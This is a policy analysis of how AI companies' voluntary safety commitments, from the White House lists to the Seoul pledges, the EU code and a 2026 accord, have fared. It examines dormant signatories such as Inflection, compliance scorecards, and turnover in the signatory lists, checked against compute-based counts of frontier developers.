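Inflection says its products now run on "custom fine-tuned models". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, which usually costs much less than training one from scratch. The company did not identify the underlying models, which could be its own or another developer's. It now promotes its products mainly for their emotional intelligence and personalisation.

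### Adept and Character.AI

Adept, a San Francisco start-up, made a similar deal three months after Inflection. David Luan, a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, had co-founded it in 2022 to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in other software. Adept trained its own models and raised more than $410 million.

In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan, four other co-founders and some of their colleagues. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's technology, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts*. About 20 employees stayed at Adept. The company said that continuing with its plan would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", GeekWire reported. It planned to concentrate on agents, which would still run partly on its existing models.

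The White House, Seoul and EU lists do not show that Inflection and Adept stopped training frontier models. Inflection's listing did not change, and Adept is not on any of them.

Character.AI, which ran a popular service for chatting with fictional characters, followed in August 2024. Axios reported that Google licensed the company's technology and hired founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with two dozen researchers. By October, Fortune (2024) was describing Character.AI as the latest start-up to give up making AI models. Character.AI was not on the White House or Seoul list.

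| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the deal | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Company that hired the founders | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
| Licence to the technology | Non-exclusive | Non-exclusive | Non-exclusive |
| On the White House and Seoul lists | Yes | No | No |

### How a signatory becomes dormant

Companies first run into trouble over the cost of training. Each generation of models needs more computing power than the last, and a start-up has to pay for it before knowing whether the model will sell. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to cover the cost of Inflection's models because Pi had so few users. *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Adept's plans faced the same problem.

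A start-up that tries to raise more money has to compete for it with much larger rivals. At about the time Character.AI gave up making models, OpenAI completed what was then the largest funding round in history, at a valuation of $157 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly asked investors not to back competitors such as Anthropic and xAI.

The next step is a deal with a company that can afford to keep training. Critics think large companies prefer licence-and-hire deals because a full purchase would attract more attention from regulators. That may be part of the reason, but the US Federal Trade Commission still investigated Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection and sent Amazon questions about Adept.

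Microsoft and Amazon said they had little use for the rest of each business. Microsoft told the CMA that it already had a chatbot and did not want Pi's users or another trademark. Amazon said it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology. Albergotti found it plausible that Amazon wanted only the people, and that Adept's founders arranged for the payment so their investors would not lose money. Those investors roughly recovered the $414 million they had put in, and Adept received about $25 million.

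Under either explanation, the start-up survives as a separate company with its name, its products and some money. It needs a cheaper line of business, usually selling to other companies. It also stays on any list of companies making commitments, because nothing obliges it to report that its founders have left or its plans have changed.

A full purchase might not have made the change any more visible, since the Seoul list did not change when SpaceX bought xAI.

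The founders and researchers moved to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which are all on both the White House and Seoul lists, so any frontier model they help build there is covered by those commitments. Adept and Character.AI had made neither set of commitments. The deals did not take frontier work outside the commitments, but they did concentrate it in fewer companies.

### What is left of the promise

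Inflection's promises still stand, but they may apply to very little. The White House clause it accepted covers new models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4. By Inflection's own account, its best model before the 2024 deal came close to GPT-4 but didn't beat it. If the clause is read literally, the duties tied to particular models, such as red-teaming, may never have applied to anything the company had released by then. In 2024, Inflection stopped trying to build models that would have been covered.

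The September 2023 clause compares a new model with its maker's own best model, so the larger models that White described would probably have counted under it. A company could therefore be active under this clause while being dormant under the other.

The Seoul commitments require no more of a company in this position. Signatories promise to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly", according to the UK government, and Inflection has no model today that plausibly counts as frontier.

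However, Inflection did promise to publish a safety framework, and METR lists it among the signatories that have not. METR evidently does not count the company's earlier policy on frontier safety as the promised framework. Naver, G42 and Magic all published frameworks although none of them was clearly at the frontier, which would weaken any argument that Inflection has nothing to put in one because it has no frontier models. Inflection also still had a reasonable claim to be near the frontier in May 2024, when it agreed to the deadline.

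Microsoft, also a signatory, received a copy of Inflection's technology, but neither the White House text nor the Seoul text specifies who is responsible for a model that one company licenses to another. The most sensible reading is that each company is responsible for what it does with its own copy. Microsoft would have to test any new frontier model it built with the technology, and Inflection would remain responsible for the versions it sells.

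Some of Inflection's customers run its models on their own computers. White gave the example of a wealth management business whose data cannot leave its network. A model installed this way is only as safe from theft as the customer's systems. The White House commitment to protect unreleased weights could apply to such a model, but only if it were powerful enough.

This may not matter for safety, because the commitments are mainly about the dangers of the most capable models, and a company that doesn't build such models can't create those dangers. Leaving Inflection on the list also has an advantage. If it returned to frontier training, it would already have promised to test its models and to halt development if the risk were severe, so nobody would need to negotiate a new signature.

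The disadvantage is that readers who assume that all twenty companies on the Seoul list are frontier developers will overestimate how many there are. They might also blame six companies equally for having no safety framework, although Mistral was still training large models and Inflection had stopped trying to match the leaders.

Inflection has not said publicly whether it still considers itself bound by the White House commitments. Its 2023 statement on them is still on its website. This doesn't suggest a withdrawal, but it is only weak evidence that the promise continues, since companies often leave old announcements online.

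### Signatories that are harder to classify

Stability AI, which signed in the second White House round, went through a crisis at almost the same time as Inflection. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, was no longer chief executive when *Do shake-ups at 2 high-profile AI companies signal more to come?* (Kopytoff, 2024) covered both companies. The change of chief executive doesn't show that Stability AI stopped training models.

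It is also unclear whether 01.AI and Magic, which joined the Seoul list in February 2025, have stopped training frontier models. 01.AI later changed its strategy, but that could mean anything from giving up training to selling its models differently. Magic had released no newer model to the public by the end of 2025, but it may have been training one in private.

The status of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi is uncertain for another reason. It never stopped training models, but it turned to much smaller ones. If none of these matches the leading models, the Seoul commitments don't cover them, and the institute is as dormant as Inflection, even though it didn't lose its founders or make a deal with another company.

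Inflection is easy to identify as a company that stopped training frontier models because its founders were well known, Microsoft paid a large sum and a regulator published a long investigation. A company that slowly cuts its training budget attracts much less notice, so known cases are likely to over-represent licence-and-hire deals. Counting only Inflection, at least one in sixteen companies on the White House list and one in twenty on the Seoul list has stopped. The true share is hard to establish because companies don't always disclose what they are training.

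## Studies of whether signatories kept their commitments

Studies of how companies behaved after signing seem more useful than the lists themselves for finding dormant signatories, because a company that has moved into another business should have done less to keep its promises. But companies also score badly in these studies for reasons unrelated to a change of business.

The most thorough study, by Wang and colleagues, covers all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the White House text. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase describes. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

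### Scores by signing round

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. The average for all sixteen companies is 52.3% in the full version of the paper. In the abridged conference version, Wang and colleagues give it as 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the main text. The scores below come from the full version. The scores for Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are higher in its text than in its table, and only the table's figures fit the averages.

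| Signatories | Score |
|---|---|
| First round, July 2023 (seven companies) | 69.0% on average |
| First round without Inflection | 74.4% on average |
| Second round, September 2023 (eight companies) | 42.5% on average |
| Third round, July 2024 (Apple alone) | 13.3% |
| Inflection | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Scale AI | 36.7% |

Wang and colleagues doubt that time explains the gap in scores between the first two rounds of signatories, since both groups had at least 15 months to act and publish. They suspect that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. Apple had only five months, so its score is weaker evidence of how seriously it took the commitments.

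Inflection joined in the first round with the leading companies, but its score was similar to those of second-round companies. The other six first-round companies all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, and Inflection does not. Membership gave each of them a slight advantage of two points, on indicators for exchanging information with other companies. Without those two indicators, the six would still average about 73%, against 39% for Inflection.

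The signatories scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Inflection, Stability AI, Scale AI, Apple and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. A single point changes a company's score by 3.3 percentage points, and two researchers who scored every company separately agreed on only 76% of their 480 decisions before the whole team resolved the disagreements. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, although two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, since companies earned about half of the available points.

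### Scoring a company with no new models

Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, or on its main AI product if the company generally did not build models. They made no exception for a company that had trained no models since signing. They would judge such a company on an old model that neither White House scope clause covers, and it could lose all three points for red-teaming even though it had nothing it was obliged to test.

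Inflection's position was slightly different because it had released Inflection 3.0 in 2024. It earned 11 points, but four were for watermarking, where Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies whose main models do not produce audio or images. It earned seven points on the other 26 indicators, or 27%.

Inflection's score may be too high. The company earned one point for a pilot scheme that rewarded outsiders for finding flaws and another for a safety team with the power to block malicious users. The evidence for both was a policy that Inflection wrote in 2023. By the end of 2024, almost all of its staff had been at Microsoft for nine months, so the safety team may no longer have existed. Only Google and Inflection earned the safety team point in the main results.

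Scale AI and Stability AI reached the same total as Inflection. Scale AI also received the four automatic points. Stability AI, which makes image models, did not, but it earned three of the four by adopting an industry standard for labelling AI-made content.

The study is also inconsistent about companies that do not build frontier models. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give Palantir all three points for protecting weights because, to their knowledge, it is not a frontier developer, but in the main results they give it none. The main text of the abridged version reports an average of 22.9% for this commitment, which is the average if Palantir gets full marks. The same allowance would have raised Inflection and Scale AI from 37% to 47%.

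### Is it fair to score disclosure?

Companies promised to publish information in only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting. A company could therefore keep the other seven without publishing any evidence and get a very low score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is reasonable to ask for public evidence because the commitments were public and prominent, and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They add that relying on a company's own publications is fairer, since each company then controls its score.

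They also argue that most companies could reveal more without harming themselves. At least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points for protecting model weights, so companies can evidently disclose some information without compromising security.

The objection is that withholding information can be responsible. A detailed account of a company's security measures could help a thief, and a company may not be free to publish what it tells a government. Wang and colleagues accept both points. Their defence is a good argument for more transparency, but it doesn't show that a missing document is evidence that a company did nothing.

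Letters from the companies show how much a search of public documents can miss. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies while preparing *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), its review of the 27 companies that signed a separate agreement on AI and elections in Munich in February 2024. Amazon and Google had also signed the White House commitments, so the Brennan Center asked them about those as well.

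Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon used outside red-teamers. Replying for Amazon in an email to the Brennan Center, Schrantz (2025) wrote that the company had worked with others on red-teaming methods that drew on their expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If this is accurate, Amazon may have lost that point because it published too little.

Google's reply, in the same collection as Schrantz's, was less useful. Google said it trains and stores its models on its own infrastructure, where it can apply a general security framework. Wang and colleagues do not accept general security practices as evidence that a company protects model weights, so this reply probably would not have earned Google another point.

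According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), its staff accepted the companies' written claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information. But in its detailed evaluations, the Brennan Center marked one company's lack of an email reply as "Commitment not met" on all eight election commitments. The same company still got an overall rating of "Commitment met" on four of them, because the overall ratings also drew on other documents.

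A high score can also be misleading, because Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against those steps. For example, they gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

OpenAI received full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. But a few months earlier, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had reported that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, the independent researcher who made that criticism, thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. He said the wording was so vague that even a programme with many exclusions arguably complied. OpenAI may have changed its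 programme before the end of 2024, or the researchers may have interpreted the commitment differently.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

A company's silence is easier to interpret under the Seoul commitments, which required signatories to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. A company that had not published one by then missed the deadline, whatever it was doing in private.

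In March 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. METR still listed twelve in December, as follows.

| | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Joined in February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | | MiniMax, 01.AI |

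IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. METR counts neither as a full framework. By its count, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published one.

The Midas Project (2025), which applied a stricter test, announced on 19 February that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. No company got a grade higher than B-. METR counts Meta and xAI as having published frameworks because it recorded whether a framework existed, while The Midas Project checked whether it contained everything the company had promised. The number of companies that fully kept the promise on time is therefore probably well below twelve.

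xAI had published only a draft in February 2025. The draft applied to future models, and the company said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May and published a finished framework in August.

xAI has since updated the framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of outside experts graded nine companies. The reviewers found some of its risk thresholds useful. But they criticised xAI for not specifying who decides what to do when a model crosses one, and for having no body to audit or oversee those decisions. They considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding" as a result. xAI has therefore produced the document it promised at Seoul, but the document may do little to constrain it.

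Mistral had not published a framework by the deadline, and it still had none in December 2025 or in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. The reviewers also found that its leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismissed them. Mistral may have written a framework for regulators under the EU code, but that would not fulfill a promise to publish one.

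Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also had no framework in June 2026. The latest information on Inflection, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute is METR's list from December 2025, and any of these four could have published a framework since.

### The 2026 scorecard

The seven experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel used 37 indicators, only one of which is about the Seoul commitments. The others include safety test results, protection for whistleblowers and the harm a company's products have already done.

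| Company | Score (an A is 4.0) | On the Seoul list | Own safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Yes | No |

xAI scored lower than two companies with no framework, and had fallen from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition. The reviewers criticised it heavily because people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including minors. It also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition. A published framework is therefore a poor guide to a company's overall safety record.

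The index leaves out thirteen of the twenty companies on the Seoul list: Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Magic, Microsoft, MiniMax, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and 01.AI. Of the sixteen White House signatories, it includes only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The institute mainly chose companies with the strongest models on a public leaderboard in April 2026, or former leaders still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Companies that stop training frontier models will therefore tend to drop out of the index, so it can't show whether they are still keeping their commitments.

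Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) has a similar gap. It covers thirteen developers, including Amazon, IBM, Mistral and xAI, but not Inflection, Stability AI, Scale AI or Apple. Neither index updates the scores that those four companies received for 2024.

The companies at the top of the 2026 index have also changed what they promise. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also highlights this finding. Anthropic, for instance, had promised to pause on its own if necessary, but now promises to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do.

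This seems inconsistent with the Seoul promise to halt work on a model that remains too dangerous. Whether any of the four has broken that promise depends on how that company set its thresholds and whether a model has crossed them.

### From a low score to an exit

A company may score zero on one of Wang and colleagues' indicators because it broke a promise, did not disclose what it did, or had nothing to report. A zero can also reflect a disagreement between the company and the researchers about what the promise means. Meta, for example, claimed to share information about risks by publishing details of its models' abilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing information beyond what was already public.

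Meta also came closest to admitting a failure. The White House commitments include paying attention to whether models can copy themselves, and a Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not test for this specifically. The spokesperson said Meta did test whether its models could hack on their own, which might be an early sign of the same ability. The lack of a specific test may not be a breach, because Meta's models may have been too weak to fall under the July 2023 scope clause.

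The public reporting commitment can be checked even when a company is silent, because it is a promise to publish. The average score for it was 64%. Stability AI scored 57%, Inflection and Scale AI each scored 43%, and Apple scored 14%. A low score here is better evidence of a failure than a zero for protecting model weights, although a company with no new model in scope had nothing it had to report.

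A low score doesn't distinguish a company that has left the frontier from one that was never there. Apple had the lowest score, although it had only just joined the commitments. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI tied for the next-lowest. Of these five, only Inflection is known to have stopped frontier training, while Adobe, Palantir and Scale AI had other main businesses when they signed.

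A high score also does not reliably predict that a company will sign the next set of commitments. Microsoft scored 73% and Amazon 67%, but neither signed the White House accord of 2026, while Nvidia, which scored 50%, did. The other four companies from the Biden-era list that signed the accord all scored at least 67%. This overlap between high scores and signing may only mean that leading developers publish more about their models and are also the companies that governments most want to sign.

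A second round of scoring would be more informative, because it could show whether a company's performance had fallen since it signed. Wang and colleagues note that in 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven first-round companies how they had addressed each commitment, and only Inflection did not reply. Without a second round of scoring, this is the better clue about Inflection. Heikkilä's article came out four months after most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft, so the company may have lost interest in the commitments or had nobody left to answer.

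## Measuring turnover across the lists

Overlap between the lists is simpler to measure than compliance. The five lists include 43 companies, counting the three White House rounds of 2023 and 2024 as one list and excluding the firms that the European Commission has deleted. Only 12 of the 43 are on more than one list.

| Company | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul | EU code | New Delhi | Accord of 2026 |
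|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | |
| Cohere | September 2023 | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 | | | Yes |
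| IBM | September 2023 | May 2024 | Yes | | |
| xAI | | May 2024 | One chapter | | Yes |
| Mistral | | May 2024 | Yes | | |
| Inflection | July 2023 | May 2024 | | | |
| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | | | | |
| Apple | July 2024 | | | | |
| G42, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | | May 2024 | | | |
| Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI | | February 2025 | | | |
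| AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | | | Yes | | |
| BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI, Soket | | | | Yes | |
| **Total** | **16** | **20** | **21, plus xAI** | **at least 11** | **6** |

The EU column follows the European Commission's September 2026 list. The New Delhi names come from The Asia Group, whose list may be incomplete.

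Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only companies on all five lists. Meta is missing only from the EU code, while Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere are missing only from the accord. All 12 companies that appear on more than one list are on the Seoul list, so it is the best single baseline.

### Retention and overlap

The Seoul list includes all seven companies from the first White House round and three of the eight from the second, but not Apple. It therefore retains 10 of the 16 White House signatories, or 62.5%. The two lists have 26 distinct names between them (16 + 20 − 10), so their overlap is 10/26, or 38%.

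The table gives the same measures for the other pairs, not counting xAI's partial signature of the EU code. The "highest possible" column shows what retention would have been if earlier signatories had filled every place on the later list.

| Earlier list → later list | Names kept | Retention | Highest possible | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 → Seoul | 7 of 7 | 100% | 100% | 7/20 = 35% |
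| White House, September 2023 → Seoul | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 100% | 3/25 = 12% |
| White House, all rounds → Seoul | 10 of 16 | 62.5% | 100% | 10/26 = 38% |
| White House, all rounds → EU code | 7 of 16 | 44% | 100% | 7/30 = 23% |
| White House, all rounds → New Delhi | 7 of 16 | 44% | 69% | 7/20 = 35% |
| White House, July 2023 → accord | 4 of 7 | 57% | 86% | 4/9 = 44% |
| White House, all rounds → accord | 5 of 16 | 31% | 37.5% | 5/17 = 29% |
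| Seoul → EU code | 8 of 20 | 40% | 100% | 8/33 = 24% |
| Seoul → New Delhi | 7 of 20 | 35% | 55% | 7/24 = 29% |
| Seoul → accord | 6 of 20 | 30% | 30% | 6/20 = 30% |
| EU code → accord | 3 of 21 | 14% | 29% | 3/24 = 12.5% |
| New Delhi → accord | 4 of 11 | 36% | 55% | 4/13 = 31% |

The EU list kept changing after the New Delhi list came out, so neither is clearly the earlier one. The two lists share six of 26 names, an overlap of 23%.

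Retention from Seoul to the accord is the second-lowest in the table, mostly because the accord's list is so short. All six companies on it were already on the Seoul list, so retention was as high as a list of six allows.

American companies were also more likely to sign the accord. Of the 20 Seoul signatories, six of the 11 American companies signed it (55%), and none of the other nine did.

Any provider can sign the EU code, so a limit on the list's length doesn't explain its low figures. Nine White House signatories are missing from it. Some of them may have no general-purpose model to register, but Meta and Nvidia do.

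### How the counting rules change the result

Some of these figures depend on decisions that reasonable people could make differently.

| Decision | Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count xAI's one chapter as a signature | Seoul → EU code | 8/20 = 40% | 9/20 = 45% |
| Count xAI's one chapter as a signature | EU code → accord | 3/21 = 14% | 4/22 = 18% |
| Remove Inflection as dormant | White House, July 2023 → accord | 4/7 = 57% | 4/6 = 67% |
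| Remove Inflection as dormant | White House, all rounds → Seoul | 10/16 = 62.5% | 9/15 = 60% |
| Remove Inflection, 01.AI, Magic and the Technology Innovation Institute | Seoul → accord | 6/20 = 30% | 6/16 = 37.5% |
| Treat xAI and SpaceXAI as two companies | Seoul → accord | 6/20 = 30% | 5/20 = 25% |
| Leave out Apple, which signed after the Seoul summit | White House, all rounds → Seoul | 10/16 = 62.5% | 10/15 = 67% |
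| Use the EU list of April 2026 | EU code → accord | 3/21 = 14% | 3/28 = 11% |

Removing a dormant company can lower retention. Inflection signed at the White House and at Seoul, so removing it leaves one fewer returning company. By contrast, none of the eight firms deleted from the EU code's list signed the accord, so deleting them raised the code's retention rate.

xAI and SpaceXAI should count as one company, since only the owner and the name changed. The company's partial signature of the EU code belongs in a comparison with the Seoul list, because the chapter it accepted is the one on severe risks.

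The case for removing dormant companies is weaker. Inflection's retreat is well documented, but the evidence on 01.AI, Magic and the Technology Innovation Institute is too limited to justify removing them.

### Developers that train at frontier scale

The lists can also be compared with a count by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Epoch looked for publicly disclosed models whose training took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risk.

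OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to reach the threshold, in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. No other developer in the count had released such a model when the White House announced its first seven signatories that July. Inflection and Google announced theirs by the end of the year. The count for 2023 therefore has three developers, all from the first White House round, while the White House list had 15 names by the end of that year.

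By June 2025 the count had grown to 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of the 33. The other nine developers were Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, xAI and Zhipu.

Nine of the 12 companies are on the Seoul list. The other three are the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. None of them is on any of the five rosters, although Huawei endorsed the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024.

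Signatories with no model in the count far outnumber developers in the count that are missing from the lists. Eleven of the 20 Seoul signatories have no model in the count: Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Magic, Microsoft, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and 01.AI. Ten of the 16 companies on the White House list have none either.

Some of these absences are more informative than others. Epoch AI reviewed Microsoft's recent releases exhaustively but checked Amazon's only briefly, so it is more likely to have missed a model from Amazon. It also found 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Epoch AI describes 01.AI's Yi Lightning model as trained with just under the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

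Many of the estimates are rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. When it tested this method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Aramco, Huawei and Inflection have no model above 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a small error or a slightly higher threshold would remove all three. The next table shows the effect of raising the threshold.

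| Minimum training compute | Developers | On the White House list | On the Seoul list | On the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The five developers left at the highest threshold are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta qualifies because of a model it was still training when Epoch AI made the estimate. These five developers and Nvidia are the signatories of the 2026 accord.

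### The frontier in 2026

No comparable count is available for 2026, and a fixed threshold would be less useful by now. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a model that matched the leading models in training compute would have used one twenty-fifth as much as the leading models of two years later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

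A fixed threshold also has the same flaw as a fixed list, because companies are never removed. Inflection still has two models in the count more than two years after it stopped training frontier models. For this reason, Epoch AI separately defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it was released.

The closest thing to a count for 2026 is an Epoch AI dataset that estimates how much computing power the leading developers use. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which are again the accord's signatories without Nvidia. This match is good evidence that the accord covers the largest American developers. It is weaker evidence about other companies, because total use includes running models for customers and Epoch AI may have left out companies for lack of data.

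Compute thresholds are most doubtful for Chinese developers, because a company that trains efficiently can build a strong model while staying below the threshold. Measures of ability therefore give different results. Tom's Hardware cites an Artificial Analysis score of 53.9 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and 47.7 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nvidia released in June 2026. Moonshot is on none of the five rosters, and Nvidia is on three.

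### Did companies enter and leave the frontier?

The contrast between Inflection and xAI best supports this explanation. Inflection had a model above Epoch AI's threshold in 2023, while xAI did not have one until Grok-2 in August 2024. By 2026 xAI was signing the accord with the other leading developers, and Inflection had not joined a new list for over two years. The lists would be a fair guide to the industry if every change followed this pattern.

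Most of the companies that dropped off the lists did not do so because they had left the frontier. Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce were never at the frontier, so leaving it cannot explain their absence from the Seoul list. Amazon and Microsoft are harder to judge. Both have far more computing power than most signatories, but neither had a model in Epoch AI's count in 2023 or in June 2025. Because their position in the count did not change, it cannot explain why they signed in 2023 and not in 2026.

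ByteDance and Huawei make the same point from the other direction. They reached the threshold and no government added them to a list.

### Did governments invite different companies?

Each government's list leans towards companies that the government had reason to want. Fourteen of the 16 White House signatories are American, as are all six on the accord. At least four of the 11 companies on the New Delhi list are Indian, and none of them is on any other list. Infosecurity Magazine called the companies at Bletchley Park "Western-centric" and contrasted them with the wider group at Seoul.

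Nationality accounts for much of the apparent turnover after Seoul. Fourteen of the 20 Seoul signatories are missing from the accord, and nine of those are based outside the United States. The other five are Amazon, IBM, Inflection, Magic and Microsoft.

However, no government has published which companies it invited, so this explanation rests on patterns in who signed, and some of those patterns don't fit. Stability AI is based in London and had already made the White House commitments, but it is missing from the list that Britain drew up with South Korea. The explanation also doesn't fit the EU code well, because companies can join it without an invitation.

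Industry also had a part in the choosing. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the accord to Meta's chief executive.

### Did companies refuse particular texts?

Meta provides the clearest evidence, since it signed the other four texts but publicly refused the EU code. xAI accepted one chapter of the code and explained its objections to the rest.

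Amazon and Microsoft also plausibly refused to join the accord, since their representatives attended the lunch where its signatories agreed to it. Both had signed another pledge for the same administration six months earlier. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) lists them with Google, Meta, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI as promising that new data centres would not raise household electricity prices. So neither company was avoiding White House pledges in general, but signing one about electricity reveals little about their view of external auditors.

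Which companies sign a statement also depends on what it says. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Palantir and Mistral signed a 2026 letter supporting models with open weights, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. The letter is not a safety commitment.

The weakness of this explanation is that refusals rarely leave a record. Neither the company that turns down an invitation nor the government that sent it has much reason to publicise the refusal.

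### Assigning the changes

The table matches each major change with the explanation that has the most evidence behind it.

| Change | Explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection missing from the three newer rosters | Left the frontier | Good, though nobody has said whether it received invitations |
| xAI on the Seoul list and the accord after missing the White House list | Entered the frontier | Good for the accord; weaker for Seoul, which it joined before Grok-2 |
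| Mistral on the Seoul list but no American list | Entered the frontier, and different invitations | Moderate; it had no model when the first White House rounds took place |
| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI missing from the Seoul list | Different invitations | Moderate; the Seoul text had little to do with their main work |
| G42, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu on the Seoul list | Different invitations | Moderate; British officials wanted companies from across the world |
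| Four Indian firms on the New Delhi list | Different invitations | Moderate; India was the host |
| Nine non-American Seoul signatories missing from the accord | Different invitations | Moderate; every signatory is American |
| Meta missing from the EU code | Refused the text | Strong; Meta gave its reasons |
| xAI's signature of one chapter | Refused the rest of the text | Strong; xAI gave its reasons |
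| Amazon and Microsoft missing from the accord | Cannot be assigned | Refusal is the most likely, but neither is known to have explained |
| Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI added to the Seoul list | Cannot be assigned | No record of who approached whom |
| Apple missing from the Seoul list | Cannot be assigned | No known invitation or refusal |
| Nvidia missing from the EU code | Cannot be assigned | It has general-purpose models but is not known to have commented |
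| IBM and Magic missing from the accord | Cannot be assigned | No known invitation or refusal |
| Eight firms deleted from the EU code | Cannot be assigned | The Commission gave no reason |

Some of the gaps would be easy to close. The White House could publish the draft's circulation list, which would show whether Amazon and Microsoft had time to consider the accord. British officials could say whether Nvidia asked to join the Seoul list or they invited it. The EU deletions are harder to explain, because the eight small firms may each have had a different reason.
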